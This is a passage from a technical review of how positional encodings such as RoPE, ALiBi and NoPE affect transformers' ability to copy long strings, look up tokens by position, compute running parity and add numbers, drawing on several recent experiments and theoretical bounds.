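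The likely reason is that short-window matching no longer fits such data. In a 100-token string where one symbol has probability 0.95, a matcher needs a window of about 78 tokens to reduce false matches to 0.01 per step. The model therefore has to learn to match very long contexts, use some form of position lookup, or combine the two.

With every one of these encodings, the models failed on strings longer than 100 tokens. In this copy template, the token to copy is *n* + 2 places back for a string of *n* tokens, so training strings of 1 to 100 tokens involve offsets from 3 to 102. A model can fit them with a separate solution for each length, or with a position signal precise enough for 100 places, and neither has to work at length 101.

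These results are averages over eight training runs for each combination of model size and encoding, because accuracy varied noticeably between runs, especially near the 100-token limit. The main text describes the uniform runs, but according to the appendix all training used imbalanced strings, so the exact settings of the uniform runs are unclear.

### Attention maps of a small RoPE model

To see how a trained model copies, Wen and colleagues examined a separate RoPE model that they had trained on imbalanced strings of up to 100 tokens. It had two heads in its first layer and one in its second. An attention map plots the current token along one axis and the tokens it attends to along the other. A head that always attends to the same token produces a straight stripe, and a head that always attends to the token a fixed distance back produces a diagonal.

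The first layer had both patterns. The stripes fell on the delimiter tokens between the source and the copy, which are natural reference points for measuring position. Wen and colleagues interpret the diagonals as typical of induction heads. In the second layer, they looked at a 100-token string that the model had miscopied. The head attended to the correct source tokens, but at regular intervals it also gave large weights to wrong tokens nearby. They conclude that the model mixes the two algorithms, and that the position-based one fails on longer strings and the matching one fails on repetitive strings.

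A map for a string longer than those in training supports the point about length. Once the copy passed the longest trained position, the stripes on the anchors developed gaps and then stopped.

The case for matching is weaker. A head in the first layer can't perform induction alone, so its diagonals could at most be the previous-token half of the induction circuit. A clean diagonal in the last layer doesn't identify the algorithm either, because the correct source token is always the same distance back within one string. A head that matches correctly and a head that looks up positions correctly therefore produce identical attention maps.

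The misplaced attention could also come from an imprecise position lookup. Under RoPE, the score is a sum of cosines of the distance, so a head tuned to one distance has smaller peaks at other distances. These peaks could produce errors at regular intervals even where the local context does not match. Checking whether the tokens just before each wrongly attended position equal the last few copied tokens could distinguish the two explanations, but Wen and colleagues do not report such a check.

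All of this evidence is correlational. A head can attend strongly to a delimiter even if later layers don't use what it retrieves, as happens with attention sinks. Disabling the head and measuring how much accuracy drops would test whether the model needs it. The attention maps also come from a two-layer model, while the accuracy results come from models with one and twelve layers.

### The same data with different encodings

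In a complementary experiment, Guo and colleagues trained five versions of a 6-layer transformer that differed only in positional encoding, with three random seeds for each. The task was to copy strings of 1 to 2,000 lowercase letters and then produce an end marker. In training, 80% of the strings consisted of blocks of repeated letters, 10% were random and 10% repeated a single letter throughout.

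They scored 96 strings per seed for each length and type, and counted a string as correct only if every letter and the end marker were right. At each step they gave the model the correct copy so far. This does not inflate the scores, because a model that makes no errors this way also makes none when it continues from its own output. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of exact-copy accuracy over the three seeds at 1,993 letters, just inside the training range.

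| Encoding | Random letters | Blocks of repeated letters | One letter throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoPE | 75.0% ± 24.4 | 0.0% ± 0.0 | 4.9% ± 8.4 |
| RoPE | 97.2% ± 3.0 | 80.9% ± 7.1 | 25.7% ± 36.7 |
| ALiBi | 99.7% ± 0.6 | 92.7% ± 3.8 | 12.2% ± 8.0 |
| Hard-ALiBi | 100.0% ± 0.0 | 21.5% ± 12.9 | 5.6% ± 0.6 |
| Sinusoidal | 96.9% ± 2.1 | 0.7% ± 0.6 | 2.8% ± 3.9 |

The encoding and the training data must both matter. A lack of repetitive training data can't explain the low scores, because a run of 110,000 updates, with 32 strings in each, includes about 350,000 strings that repeat a single letter, or roughly seven for every combination of letter and length. The data also can't explain why ALiBi copied 93% of the block strings and NoPE none, since both trained on the same mixture. But the encoding alone didn't decide the outcome, because Wen and colleagues changed it by switching from uniform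 to imbalanced strings.

It is less clear how the encoding matters. Wen and colleagues argue that encodings whose scores depend only on distance make position lookup hard. If so, an encoding that marks every index should do better on repetitive text. But the sinusoidal encoding, which marks every index, did far worse than RoPE and ALiBi on block strings and no better on single-letter strings.

One reason may be that the model still has to subtract positions to find the source token, which it can do only approximately. Guo and colleagues did not test this explanation.

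ALiBi and RoPE may do well on block strings because each change of letter provides a nearby landmark, with blocks averaging about 100 letters in the test strings. A model could measure how far it is past the last change and find the matching place in the source, which combines matching with position information over short distances. In a string of one letter, the nearest landmark is a delimiter up to 2,000 places back. Even the ALiBi head with the smallest slope, 1/256, reduces the weight of a token that far back to 0.04% of what it would otherwise be. This would explain ALiBi's drop from 93% to 12%, but the explanation is also untested.

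Learning where a run of one letter ends also barely lowers the training loss, because the loss is averaged over tokens. A model that always copies the letter and gives the end marker a constant probability of 1 in 2,000 has a total loss of about 8.6 nats on a 2,000-letter run, or 0.004 nats per token. Guessing letters at random gives a loss of 3.3 nats per token.

The spread across seeds points to an influence besides encoding and data. RoPE's three scores on single-letter strings have a mean of 25.7% and a standard deviation of 36.7 points, which is possible only if one score is about 68% and the other two are below 10%. The runs differed only in their random starting weights and in the samples drawn from the same training mixture. Training with RoPE can evidently find a much better solution, but in two of these three runs it did not.

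Longer training might have changed some of these results. Guo and colleagues started to wind down a run once its loss had not improved for 12,500 updates, so runs lasted about 81,000 to 145,000 of the permitted 320,000 updates. But loss can fall sharply after a long plateau, as it did in a model that they gave an encoding of their own choosing and did not stop under this rule.

### Rankings that change with the test

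Earlier comparisons ranked the same encodings differently. In 2023, Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models of about 107 million parameters from scratch on ten tasks, including copying, addition and sorting. At the trained lengths, almost every model was close to perfect. On longer inputs, NoPE and the T5 bias did best, ALiBi came in the middle, and the sinusoidal encoding and RoPE did poorly.

Length explains part of the difference between NoPE's success there and its poor results in Guo and colleagues' experiment, since the earlier models trained on instances of up to 20 items. The definition of copying explains another part. Huang and colleagues point out in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* that the 2023 copying task had three variants, and that two of them required only the right number of tokens, whatever they were. NoPE did well on these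 two. On the variant that required real copying, neither NoPE nor the sinusoidal encoding worked at twice the training length.

A model with absolute encodings that trains only on short inputs usually never learns to use the codes of later positions. Huang and colleagues also removed this handicap by placing each training input at a random starting point within a longer range, so that every position vector took part in training. They trained their models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested length generalization on inputs of 101 to 150. With learned absolute vectors, copying extended to the longer inputs only when no token repeated. Unfamiliar position codes therefore do not explain the failure on repeated text.

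The ranking of ALiBi and Hard-ALiBi also reverses with the choice of test strings. Hard-ALiBi, the design that favors matching most strongly, did best on random strings. Jelassi and colleagues found that it copied them far beyond its training length, while ordinary ALiBi struggled, and *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024) adopted it for that reason. On Guo and colleagues' block strings, which have long runs, ALiBi scored 93% and Hard-ALiBi 21%.

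Larger models trained on ordinary data add little to the comparison. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on computer code with RoPE, ALiBi and NoPE. Perplexity was similar up to the training length of 1,024 tokens. Beyond that, it rose steeply for RoPE but stayed stable for ALiBi and NoPE up to almost twice the training length. After fine-tuning on the ten tasks, all three performed identically, which the researchers attribute to the test inputs being much shorter than the training context.

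### A positional task that suits RoPE

RoPE can do well when the answer depends on position, which suggests that it doesn't simply discourage the use of position. In *Deconstructing Positional Information*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a 6-layer model on inputs that each contained two special "trigger" words, and the model had to classify how far apart they were. The model learned fastest with RoPE and reached 92.6% accuracy. Absolute encodings came second, ALiBi did poorly, and the T5 bias and NoPE failed, with NoPE at 3.5%.

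This task is close to the first step of copying by position, in which each token has to register its distance from a recognizable anchor. RoPE suits this step because rotation makes the attention score depend jointly on content and distance, whereas the T5 bias and ALiBi add a number that depends on distance but not on the tokens. But the answers were ranges of distances, so the model needed only an approximate distance, while copying requires an exact one. The model also didn't have to use the distance to retrieve anything. RoPE's success here therefore fits with its failures on long copies, since a model may learn to measure distance roughly and still be unable to fetch the 1,500th token.

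On a control task where the model counted trigger words and position didn't matter, NoPE reached 77.7% and RoPE 69.4%. ALiBi did worst, presumably because its penalty makes distant words harder to count.

Gu and colleagues also tested which heads the models needed by zeroing the output of one head at a time. In the RoPE model trained on the distance task, removing one particular first-layer head reduced accuracy by about 60%, while removing any other head made almost no difference. Unlike the attention maps, this is causal evidence about the trained model. RoPE trained on the counting task did not rely on a single head in this way, so the reliance depends on the task as well as the encoding.

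The concentration of work in a few heads reportedly did not appear in NoPE on the distance task, but this comparison is uninformative because NoPE's accuracy was only 3.5% and could hardly fall further. Adding an absolute encoding to the input of a RoPE model was a better test of whether RoPE favors concentration. This spread the work over more heads in the first layer, but the concentration returned in deeper layers.

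Gu and colleagues support this with a mathematical argument. Under idealized assumptions about early training, a small advantage in one head grows exponentially as the training signal passes back through the layers. They suspect that such specialization contributes to RoPE's trouble with longer inputs, but acknowledge that they have not tested the link. A specialized head is also not necessarily a defect, since accuracy on the distance task stayed close to its best when they gave RoPE to only one or two heads.

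### Fine-tuning on repetitive strings

The results from small models suggest that training a language model on more repetitive strings might fix the problem. Wen and colleagues tried this by fine-tuning the open model Qwen3-8B on imbalanced binary copying, but it still failed to copy reliably.

They also pretrained their own RoPE models on web text and fine-tuned them on 200,000 imbalanced copying examples, with source strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. The results below are for a 730-million-parameter model pretrained on 100 billion tokens.

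| Test strings | About 1,000 tokens | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imbalanced | 99.6% | 29.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Recursive-flip | 24.7% | 8.7% | 1.1% | 1.8% |

Copying on imbalanced strings is again near-perfect up to about the trained length and collapses beyond it. The recursive-flip results are worse than those of the small models, which had copied such strings well after training on imbalanced data alone. The difference may come from length. In an imbalanced string of 1,000 tokens, a matching window of about 160 tokens is nearly always enough, but a recursive-flip string of that length needs a window of close to 500. A model that had learned to match longer runs could therefore copy the imbalanced strings but fail on the recursive-flip ones, without learning to look up positions.

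More repetitive training data improves copying on strings like those in the data, but in this experiment it did not produce a general copying method. The encoding is at least partly responsible for the shortcut, because the gap at 1,000 tokens closed when Wen and colleagues repeated the pretraining and fine-tuning with an encoding they had designed.

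## Does rotary encoding force attention to trade content against position?

RoPE combines content and distance in a single attention score, so the score changes with distance whether or not distance matters for the task. Several recent studies argue that, as a result, a head that can distinguish neighboring positions cannot also match content reliably over long stretches of text. If they are right, RoPE makes exact lookup difficult for a reason separate from the copy task's varying offset.

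### Fast and slow channels

RoPE rotates entries in pairs, which researchers often call frequency channels. At the usual base of 10,000, their speeds range from 1 radian (57 degrees) down to about 0.0001 radians per token. The table shows how much of a channel's contribution to the score remains at three distances, if the query and key line up exactly at distance zero.

| Speed in radians per token | 1 token away | 100 tokens away | 10,000 tokens away |
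|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.86 | −0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.99995 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| 0.0001 | 1.00000 | 0.99995 | 0.54 |

The fastest channel loses almost half its contribution after one token, so it can single out a neighbor. But it repeats about every 6.28 tokens, and 44 tokens is almost exactly seven full turns, so a head that used only this channel to attend 102 tokens back would score the tokens 58 and 146 places back almost as highly. The slowest channel cannot separate neighbors, but a content match 1,000 tokens away still contributes 99.5% as much as one at the adjacent token.

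Exact lookup over a long distance therefore requires one head to combine channels of many speeds. The induction circuit is less demanding because its previous-token head can use fast channels and its matching head can use slow ones.

### What Gemma 7B does with them

Barbero and colleagues measured how Gemma 7B uses its 128 channels by averaging the lengths of the query and key within each channel over ten Shakespeare quotations. These lengths limit how much a channel can add to the score. In every layer, the slowest channels had by far the largest averages. Fast channels had noticeable averages mainly in the first and last layers. Value vectors, which RoPE does not rotate, showed no such pattern, so the rotation is probably why training shrinks the query and key entries in faster channels.

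In the first layer, two of the 16 heads stood out for their use of fast channels. One is the previous-token head described earlier, and the other attends to the current token. Its purpose is unclear, since each layer passes its input on anyway, and Barbero and colleagues suggest that it may be a quirk of training.

A third head uses both fast and slow channels. A token right after an apostrophe attends to the apostrophe, and every other token attends to the marker at the start of the text. The fast channels detect whether the apostrophe is exactly one place back, and Barbero and colleagues believe a slow channel finds the start marker from any distance. So one head can respond to content and position together, at least when the position is adjacent.

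The heavy use of slow channels also fits their argument that RoPE does not force attention to weaken with distance, since distance barely affects the attention scores of a head that keeps its content in slow channels.

Even slow channels turn. Barbero and colleagues prove that a head with a single channel must fail at content matching in a long enough text, because the rotation eventually aligns a wrong token with the query. At base 10,000, the slowest channel completes about two turns over Llama 3's 128,000-token context. At Llama 3's actual base of 500,000, it turns only a quarter of a radian. Barbero and colleagues think this slower rotation is why a larger base helps with long inputs.

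They tested the idea by training versions of their 2-billion-parameter model with some channels left unrotated. The table gives the perplexity of each version.

| Version of RoPE | Wikipedia | FlanV2 (instruction data) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, base 10,000 | 4.4627 | 6.4429 |
| Base 500,000 | 4.4485 | 6.4593 |
| Slowest quarter of channels unrotated | 4.4414 | 6.4422 |
| Slowest three-quarters unrotated | 4.5302 | 6.5111 |
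| Fastest quarter removed | 4.4592 | 6.4683 |

Freeing the slowest quarter from rotation improved perplexity by 0.5% on Wikipedia and 0.01% on FlanV2. These gains are small enough to be chance variation between training runs, but they do show that the model loses nothing without those rotations. Oka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency Bands in RoPE*, found something similar in already trained models. The largest query and key values sat in one band of channels, and stopping the rotation of every slower channel had little effect on performance.

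The last row of the table may matter more for copying. Without the fastest quarter of the channels, the fastest remaining channel turns by only about 0.1 radians per token, yet perplexity on Wikipedia was no worse than with standard RoPE. RoPE's finest position signal seems to help a model very little in predicting ordinary text.

### Training data and channel use

Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026) argue in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* that the training data determine which channels a model uses. They dispute the idea that fast channels are for position and slow channels are for content. A slow channel still carries distance, only more coarsely.

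They describe each channel by its range and its resolution. The range is the distance over which a channel's contribution falls steadily, never repeating a value. For a channel with speed $\theta$, this is $\pi/\theta$ tokens, or about 3 tokens for the fastest channel and 31,000 for the slowest. The smallest distance that a channel can resolve also grows in proportion to $1/\theta$, so a wide range always comes with poor resolution. They prove that if everything relevant to a prediction lies within $W$ tokens, the best single channel whose range covers all of it has speed $\pi/W$.

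In Qwen2.5-1.5B, all channels contributed about equally to the attention scores before training. After training, the slow channels dominated, with nearly the same pattern for general instructions as for math word problems. The preference is therefore learned and stored in the model's weights.

Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie trained a two-layer model on sequences of 4,096 noisy values. Each sequence was made of blocks, and the values within a block were identical apart from the noise. The task was always to output the value 16 places back. As the blocks lengthened from 32 to 2,048 tokens, the model relied on slower channels. Their average speed was about 3.02 divided by the block length, close to the predicted constant of $\pi$.

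This experiment kept the required offset fixed and varied only the similarity of neighboring tokens. In a long block of similar tokens, a head that attends a few positions off still finds roughly the right value, so these blocks made the model's position signal coarser. An exact-copy task penalizes small misses more than this one did, but the result is a reason to doubt that repetitive training text alone will teach precise lookup.

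A second experiment tested whether a RoPE model learns a fixed offset or one that grows with the input length when both fit the training data. The training input was a list of eight item–label pairs, and the answer was always the pair just past the middle, which at that length is a fixed number of tokens back. When Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie doubled the list, the trained model still went back the same number of tokens, so it had learned the fixed offset.

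Halving all rotation speeds at test time, a standard method for extending context windows called position interpolation, moved the model's attention toward the middle of the longer list. This works because the rotation at distance 32 then matches the original rotation at distance 16. It does not solve the copy task, where every string would need a different factor, and it halves the resolution of every channel.

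### Can one head be both positional and symbolic?

*Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) defines the conflict precisely by fixing one query and shuffling the earlier tokens. A head is positional on that input if the score at each position stays the same whichever token is there, and symbolic if each token keeps its score wherever it moves. A head with no positional encoding (NoPE) is always symbolic, and a previous-token head is positional.

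A head that is fully both must give every token the same score, which means that it doesn't select anything. Urrutia and colleagues also prove a version for heads that are only approximately positional or symbolic. Let $\lambda_j$ be the score of token $j$ in its own place, and $\lambda_{jk}$ the score it would get at place $k$. Averaging over all pairs of $j$ and $k$, their bound is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\lambda)\;\le\;\mathrm{mean}\,(\lambda_{jk}-\lambda_k)^2+\mathrm{mean}\,(\lambda_{jk}-\lambda_j)^2.$$

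The first mean is zero for a positional head, because the score at place $k$ does not depend on the token there. The second is zero for a symbolic head, because token $j$ keeps its score when it moves to place $k$. The bound holds because $\lambda_{jk}$ cannot be close to both $\lambda_j$ and $\lambda_k$ unless they are close to each other. For any three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$, $(a-c)^2+(b-c)^2\ge(a-b)^2/2$, and the average of $(\lambda_j-\lambda_k)^2/2$ over all pairs is the variance of the scores.

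This argument applies to a head with any positional encoding, so it doesn't identify a defect specific to RoPE. It also covers only one head on one input, and a model with hundreds of heads can have some that favor content and others that favor position.

Gemma-2-2b-it, a small chat model from Google, divides positional and symbolic attention among its heads and rotary channels. Urrutia and colleagues gave it a list of 256 people and their favorite colors, followed by a question about one person. They then swapped blocks of the list and measured whether each head's attention stayed in place (positional) or moved with the text (symbolic). Heads in early layers were mostly positional and heads in late layers mostly symbolic. Within heads, slowly rotating channels behaved symbolically and moderately fast ones positionally.

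The fastest channels scored high on both measures, which by the bound means their attention was nearly even. This may be partly because the method averages attention over blocks of text. The effect of a channel that repeats every six tokens could largely cancel out within a block, even if the channel separates neighboring tokens well.

These measurements are correlations, so Urrutia and colleagues also trained tiny models with one head and one channel, choosing the channel's speed in each. In one task the models had to return the symbol at a given index, and in the other they had to return the entry that matched a given symbol. Models with a slow channel failed the index task, and models with a fast channel failed the matching task.

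The index task also needs a channel that does not rotate too fast. If the speed exceeds $2\pi/n$ for an input of $n$ tokens, the channel completes a full turn within the input, and more than one position can reach the top score. When the channel was too slow, the models lost the most accuracy on answers in the middle of the input. An answer there has close competitors on both sides, while an answer at either end has them on only one.

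A single head can still mix the two behaviors. When the matching symbol occurs several times and the model has to use the last occurrence, neither a purely positional nor a purely symbolic head works. Urrutia and colleagues prove that two channels are enough, one that does not rotate and one that rotates slowly. The unrotated channel finds the matches, and the rotating one selects the last of them. Their trained models also learned this solution, provided the second channel did not rotate too fast.

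So RoPE lets a head combine content and approximate position fairly easily. But for copying, preferring the latest match is often wrong, as the ALiBi example showed.

### Longer inputs

Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, tracked both kinds of head while training a 12-layer RoPE model with one head per layer on two tasks of the same structure. In the number task, the last token is the number of places to jump back. If the model lands on another number, it jumps again, for up to four jumps in total, until it reaches a letter and outputs it. In the letter task, each jump goes from the current pair of letters to an earlier pair that begins with the current pair's last letter.

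In both tasks, accuracy reached its peak only once the heads had become clearly positional or clearly symbolic. The letter task needed only symbolic heads, while the number task needed positional heads to make the jumps and symbolic heads to carry the answer through the remaining layers. The model learned the number task one jump at a time, as more positional heads formed. It learned all versions of the letter task almost at once, because they all depended on a last-layer head that formed late.

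A head that matches letters should work much better on longer inputs than one that looks up places. Urrutia and colleagues (2026) build a single-channel head for each task and bound the gap between its best and second-best scores. A head that looks up places has to arrange all $n$ places around one circle, so the closest two are at most $2\pi/n$ apart. This limits the gap to about $2\pi^2/n^2$, which is 0.002 for 100 tokens. A head that matches letters has to fit only the alphabet on the circle. With eight letters and no rotation, the gap can be 0.29 at any length.

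The bound for lookup applies only to a head with one channel. If all 128 channels of a head at base 10,000 contribute equally, a position one token off the target scores about 3.6 below the maximum of 128, however long the input is. RoPE therefore permits better lookup than this construction suggests, but the model has to learn to coordinate many channels for every distance it may need.

The experiments matched the prediction. Urrutia and colleagues (2026) lengthened the inputs with tokens irrelevant to the answer. The letter model stayed above 90% accuracy up to 850 tokens, 53 times the original length, while the number model barely generalized.

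They also gave GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 one-jump versions of both tasks with reasoning off. At 100 tokens, all three scored below 10% on numbers and above 65% on letters. These leading models were much better at matching than at counting back. This doesn't show that RoPE causes the difference, because the models' encodings are unpublished and counting back also requires arithmetic.

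Inputs beyond the training length can also disrupt content matching. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* finds that a head's queries and keys normally form separate, tight clusters, which lets the head attend to a sink token when there is nothing to retrieve. The extra rotation in long inputs breaks down this separation.

### Semantic reversal and positional insensitivity

Du, Harris and colleagues (2026) prove in *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably* that as the context grows, a RoPE head becomes no more likely to favor a near token than a much farther one. The head also stops ranking tokens consistently, so a key that scores higher than another at one position may score lower at a different position. In both cases the probability of failure approaches 0.5, no better than guessing. The researchers report that adding heads and layers does not overcome these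 limits in practice.

The usual remedy is to raise the base. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) derived the minimum base for a given context length. According to the paper, a model whose base is too small can keep a low perplexity while losing the ability to retrieve information from far back. Du and colleagues prove that a larger base does help a head tell tokens apart, but reduces its ability to tell positions apart.

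A limit of 0.5 may not describe trained models at the lengths people use. Wu, Du and Peng, two of whom worked on that proof, explain that its approximation assumes no single channel dominates the score. In Gemma 7B, the slow channels dominate. Their rotation angles are also far from random at current lengths. For example, with Llama 3's base of 500,000 and 64 channels per head, the slowest channel needs about 2.6 million tokens for one full turn.

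Wu, Du and Peng therefore developed a theory in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* that allows channels of unequal strength. It treats the score as a function of distance $m$ with the contents of the tokens held fixed,

$$S(m)=\mathrm{Re}\sum_n z_n e^{im\omega_n},$$

where $\omega_n$ is the speed of channel $n$ and the complex number $z_n$ holds what the query and key contribute to it. They define two failures:

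- Semantic reversal occurs when a query prefers one key to another at distance zero but the order flips at some other distance. In their example, a query for a country scores "France" above "chair" at first and below it farther away.
- Positional insensitivity occurs when moving a key by one token changes the score by less than a chosen threshold. They divide the change by the overall size of the coefficients $z_n$, so that large and small vectors are comparable.

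Fast channels create a tradeoff between content and position. Sensitivity to position depends on them, because a one-token move can change the fastest channel's contribution by up to 0.96 times its strength and the slowest one's by only 0.0001 times. But over a long window, the fast channels together behave like noise around zero, with a variance of half their squared strength.

Suppose a head's preference for one key over another comes from one steady slow channel and many fast ones, and their squared strengths sum to 1. If the fast channels have a combined strength of 0.5, they add noise with a standard deviation of 0.35 to a steady part of 0.87, so the preference flips at about 0.7% of distances. If their combined strength is 0.8, it flips at about 14%. With no steady part, it flips at half of distances.

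This theory counts a channel as fast if it rotates often enough within the context window. As the window grows, more channels become fast and fewer are left to keep the preference steady. Wu, Du and Peng use this to derive a context length beyond which a preference must either flip more often than a chosen tolerance or stop responding to one-token moves.

The bound covers only one comparison between two keys in one head, with fixed contents and a roughly bell-shaped score distribution. It applies only when that comparison must be both stable and sensitive, so it does not constrain a model that leaves content matching to some heads and position to others. Inputs shorter than the bound are not guaranteed to be safe. Leaving some channels unrotated can add a preference that does not fade, but those channels do not help tell positions apart.

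The theory rules out a single head that both matches content and resolves exact positions over an unlimited distance. The two-layer construction copies by position without such a head, because it finds each token by its distance from an anchor, whatever the token is.

### The profiler on 49 task settings

Wu, Du and Peng built a diagnostic tool, RoPE Profiler, based on the two failures. During an ordinary test run, it stores queries and keys from a selection of heads, then calculates how their scores would change at other distances without running the model again. One number measures how stable the preferences between keys are, and another measures how strongly the scores respond to a move of one token.

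The analysis covered Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 49 settings from nine benchmarks, with 2,211 examples per model. Reasoning tasks looked more prone to semantic reversal than the other settings, and tasks that retrieve several items by key looked more prone to positional insensitivity. The rankings for the two models agreed fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.658. These rankings are only relative, and they do not show that either failure caused any particular wrong answer.

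As a test, they changed the strength of the fast channels in the 5% of heads whose use of them varied most between tasks. They weakened these channels or stopped their rotation in settings that looked prone to reversal, and amplified them in the others. If nothing helped, they tried again with 10% of the heads. Accuracy improved in 31 of the 49 settings for Qwen, by up to 20 percentage points, and in 32 for Llama, by up to 25.

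These gains are probably overestimates. For each setting, Wu, Du and Peng report the best of three to seven interventions, chosen and scored on the same examples, and they acknowledge that they did not check their choices on new ones. Most settings had only 25 examples, so one more right answer adds 4 points. Qwen's 20-point gain on counting the objects a person is holding came from getting six answers right instead of one. With several tries, even interventions that changed a few answers at random would often have beaten the baseline at least once.

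Amplifying the fast channels by a factor of 2.5 in 5% of Llama's heads cut its accuracy at finding a person's current location from 96% to zero.

One task bears directly on position lookup because the model had to return the item immediately before or after a given item in a list. The profiler ranked this task among the most prone to semantic reversal in Qwen, so Wu, Du and Peng weakened or froze the fast channels. Accuracy fell in 19 of 21 trials across three list lengths and never rose. Each trial had only 12 examples, but the drops are what we would expect if the model needs its fast channels to find a neighbor.

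## Does weak position lookup cause errors in retrieval and arithmetic?

Like copying, arithmetic and some retrieval tasks require a model to fetch tokens by position. To add two numbers, it has to find the digits that belong to the same column, and to answer a question about the third item in a list, it has to find that item. If weak position lookup causes errors in these tasks, models should do much better when they can solve the same problem by matching content.

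### Running parity

Ebrahimi, Panchal and Memisevic (2024), in *Your Context Is Not an Array*, tested this idea with running parity. The input is a string of bits, and for each bit the model outputs 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd and 0 if it is even. For the bits 1 0 1, the answer is 1 1 0. At each step the model has to read the next bit and the parity it just wrote, then output 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The parity it just wrote is the latest token, and the rule for combining the two is easy to learn, so Ebrahimi and colleagues suspected that models fail at reading the next bit.

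Reading the bit poses the same problem as copying by position, because the offset depends on the length of the input. When the text consists of *n* bits, a marker and then the parities, the bit needed at each step is *n* places back. Context matching can't easily replace position lookup here as it can in copying, because the output is a string of parities and does not repeat the input.

Ebrahimi and colleagues fine-tuned three small pretrained models with different encodings to compute the parity of bit strings: BLOOMZ-560M (ALiBi), Pythia-410M (RoPE) and OPT-350M (learned absolute vectors). They trained on strings of 10 to 20 bits and tested on strings of up to 60. In the standard format, BLOOMZ did little better on longer strings than a version that had to output the final parity in one step. When they instead wrote each running parity directly after its bit, the model could compute the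 next parity from the current token and the parity one place back. In this interleaved format, BLOOMZ had perfect accuracy up to 60 bits.

In a second change, Ebrahimi and colleagues left the bits and parities where they were but put a random word before each bit and the same word before its matching parity. They called these words mnemonics and drew new ones for every string. The table shows this format and the variants they compared it with. The arrow stands for the marker between input and output.

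| Format | Text for the bits 1 0 1 | Works on longer strings? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 0 1 → 1 1 0 | No |
| Interleaved | 1 1 0 1 1 0 | Yes |
| Matching words | cat 1 dog 0 sun 1 → cat 1 dog 1 sun 0 | Yes |
| Words that do not match | cat 1 dog 0 sun 1 → pen 1 cup 1 sky 0 | No |
| One symbol throughout | # 1 # 0 # 1 → # 1 # 1 # 0 | No |
| Ten color names in a cycle | red 1 green 0 yellow 1 → red 1 green 1 yellow 0 | No |
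| Numbers (bits written as *a* and *b*) | 1 b 2 a 3 b → 1 b 2 b 3 a | No |

With matching words, the model finds the earlier "sun" and reads the token after it, as an induction head does. It did almost as well when it had to write the words itself as when the researchers inserted them.

The failed variants rule out other explanations. Non-matching words make every label unique but still fail, so uniqueness alone does not help. A repeated symbol also fails, though it gives the model just as many extra tokens to use for intermediate calculations. Color names repeat every ten bits, so a search for "red" finds several candidates, as in copying repetitive text. Numbers fail even though they give each bit's index, probably because training included no number above 20.

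All these formats require the same combining rule and number of steps. Matching words would not have helped if the models had failed because they could not combine a bit with a parity or lost track of the parity over a long output. So the models' main difficulty on longer strings was finding the bit.

Attribution maps, which estimate how much each input token influences each output, support this. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained a model on at most 20 bits and made these maps for a 40-bit string. Without mnemonics, the model followed the right bits for the first 20 outputs, then the pattern became scrambled. The right bit was always 40 places back, a distance that never occurred in training, so a model that had stored distances would have failed from the first output. This suggests that the model matched the *k*-th output to the *k*-th bit by some form of index, which stopped working beyond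 the trained range. Wen and colleagues saw something similar in copying, where attention to the anchors broke off once strings were longer than any in training.

The experiment doesn't show that positional encoding is the cause, because the researchers changed the text rather than the encoding, and results were similar for ALiBi, RoPE and learned vectors. Mnemonics didn't help when Ebrahimi and colleagues trained the same architecture from random weights, which they attribute to the models lacking skills that come from pretraining on natural language. The pretrained models also relied partly on the particular words, since accuracy fell when they were trained with words as labels and tested with numbers.

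A label before every third bit worked about as well as one before every bit, but the benefit began to fade when labels were more than five bits apart. So the models could count a few places from a label, but not many.

### Addition and direct lookup

Ebrahimi and colleagues repeated the experiment with addition, training BLOOMZ on numbers of 5 to 10 digits and testing it on numbers of up to 14. When digits in the same column were marked with the same word, the model learned a procedure that also worked on longer numbers. Padding the shorter number with zeros made the task even easier.

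Later work changed the encoding instead. Zhu and colleagues trained models from scratch to add numbers of up to 40 digits and tested every combination of lengths up to 80, counting only fully correct sums. Average accuracy was 26.3% with RoPE, 22.5% with NoPE and 27.0% with FIRE. About a quarter of those combinations lie within the trained range, so a model that was perfect there and failed everywhere else would score about 25%. Their encoding, TAPE, which lets each layer update the position signal based on the text's content, reached 32.8%. Changing the encoding helped a little, but none of these models learned to add numbers of arbitrary length.

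Addition also involves carrying, so not all of its errors come from lookup. In *Indexing*, Kozachinskiy, Opazo and Urrutia (2026) tested lookup alone. Given a string of *n* bits and an index *i*, the model must return the *i*-th bit. They proved that a small one-layer transformer can do this when the index comes last. They then compared encodings in very small models with 16-entry vectors, and counted a run as successful only if the model got all 2,000 test strings right.

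| Encoding | Successful runs, 32 bits | Successful runs, 64 bits | Mean best accuracy, 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 27 | 12 of 27 | 75.8% |
| Learned absolute | 17 of 27 | 8 of 27 | 87.1% |
| Sinusoidal | 23 of 27 | 18 of 27 | 94.3% |
| RoPE | 12 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 95.0% |
| Polynomial | 27 of 27 | 26 of 27 | 98.5% |

The RoPE row covers only models with ordinary attention, while the other rows also include recurrent networks and other designs, so it is not fully comparable with them.

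The polynomial encoding gives each token two numbers, its place *p* on a scale from 0 to 1 and *p*². This makes lookup a simple dot product. If the query holds 2*i* and −1, with the wanted place *i* on the same scale, the score is

$$2ip-p^2=i^2-(i-p)^2,$$

which is largest at $p=i$. So the encoding does affect whether a small model learns exact lookup. But models with the polynomial encoding that were perfect on 64 bits scored 50% on 128, the same as guessing. Kozachinskiy and colleagues had not expected transfer, since they trained each model on a single length and scaled the positions to it.

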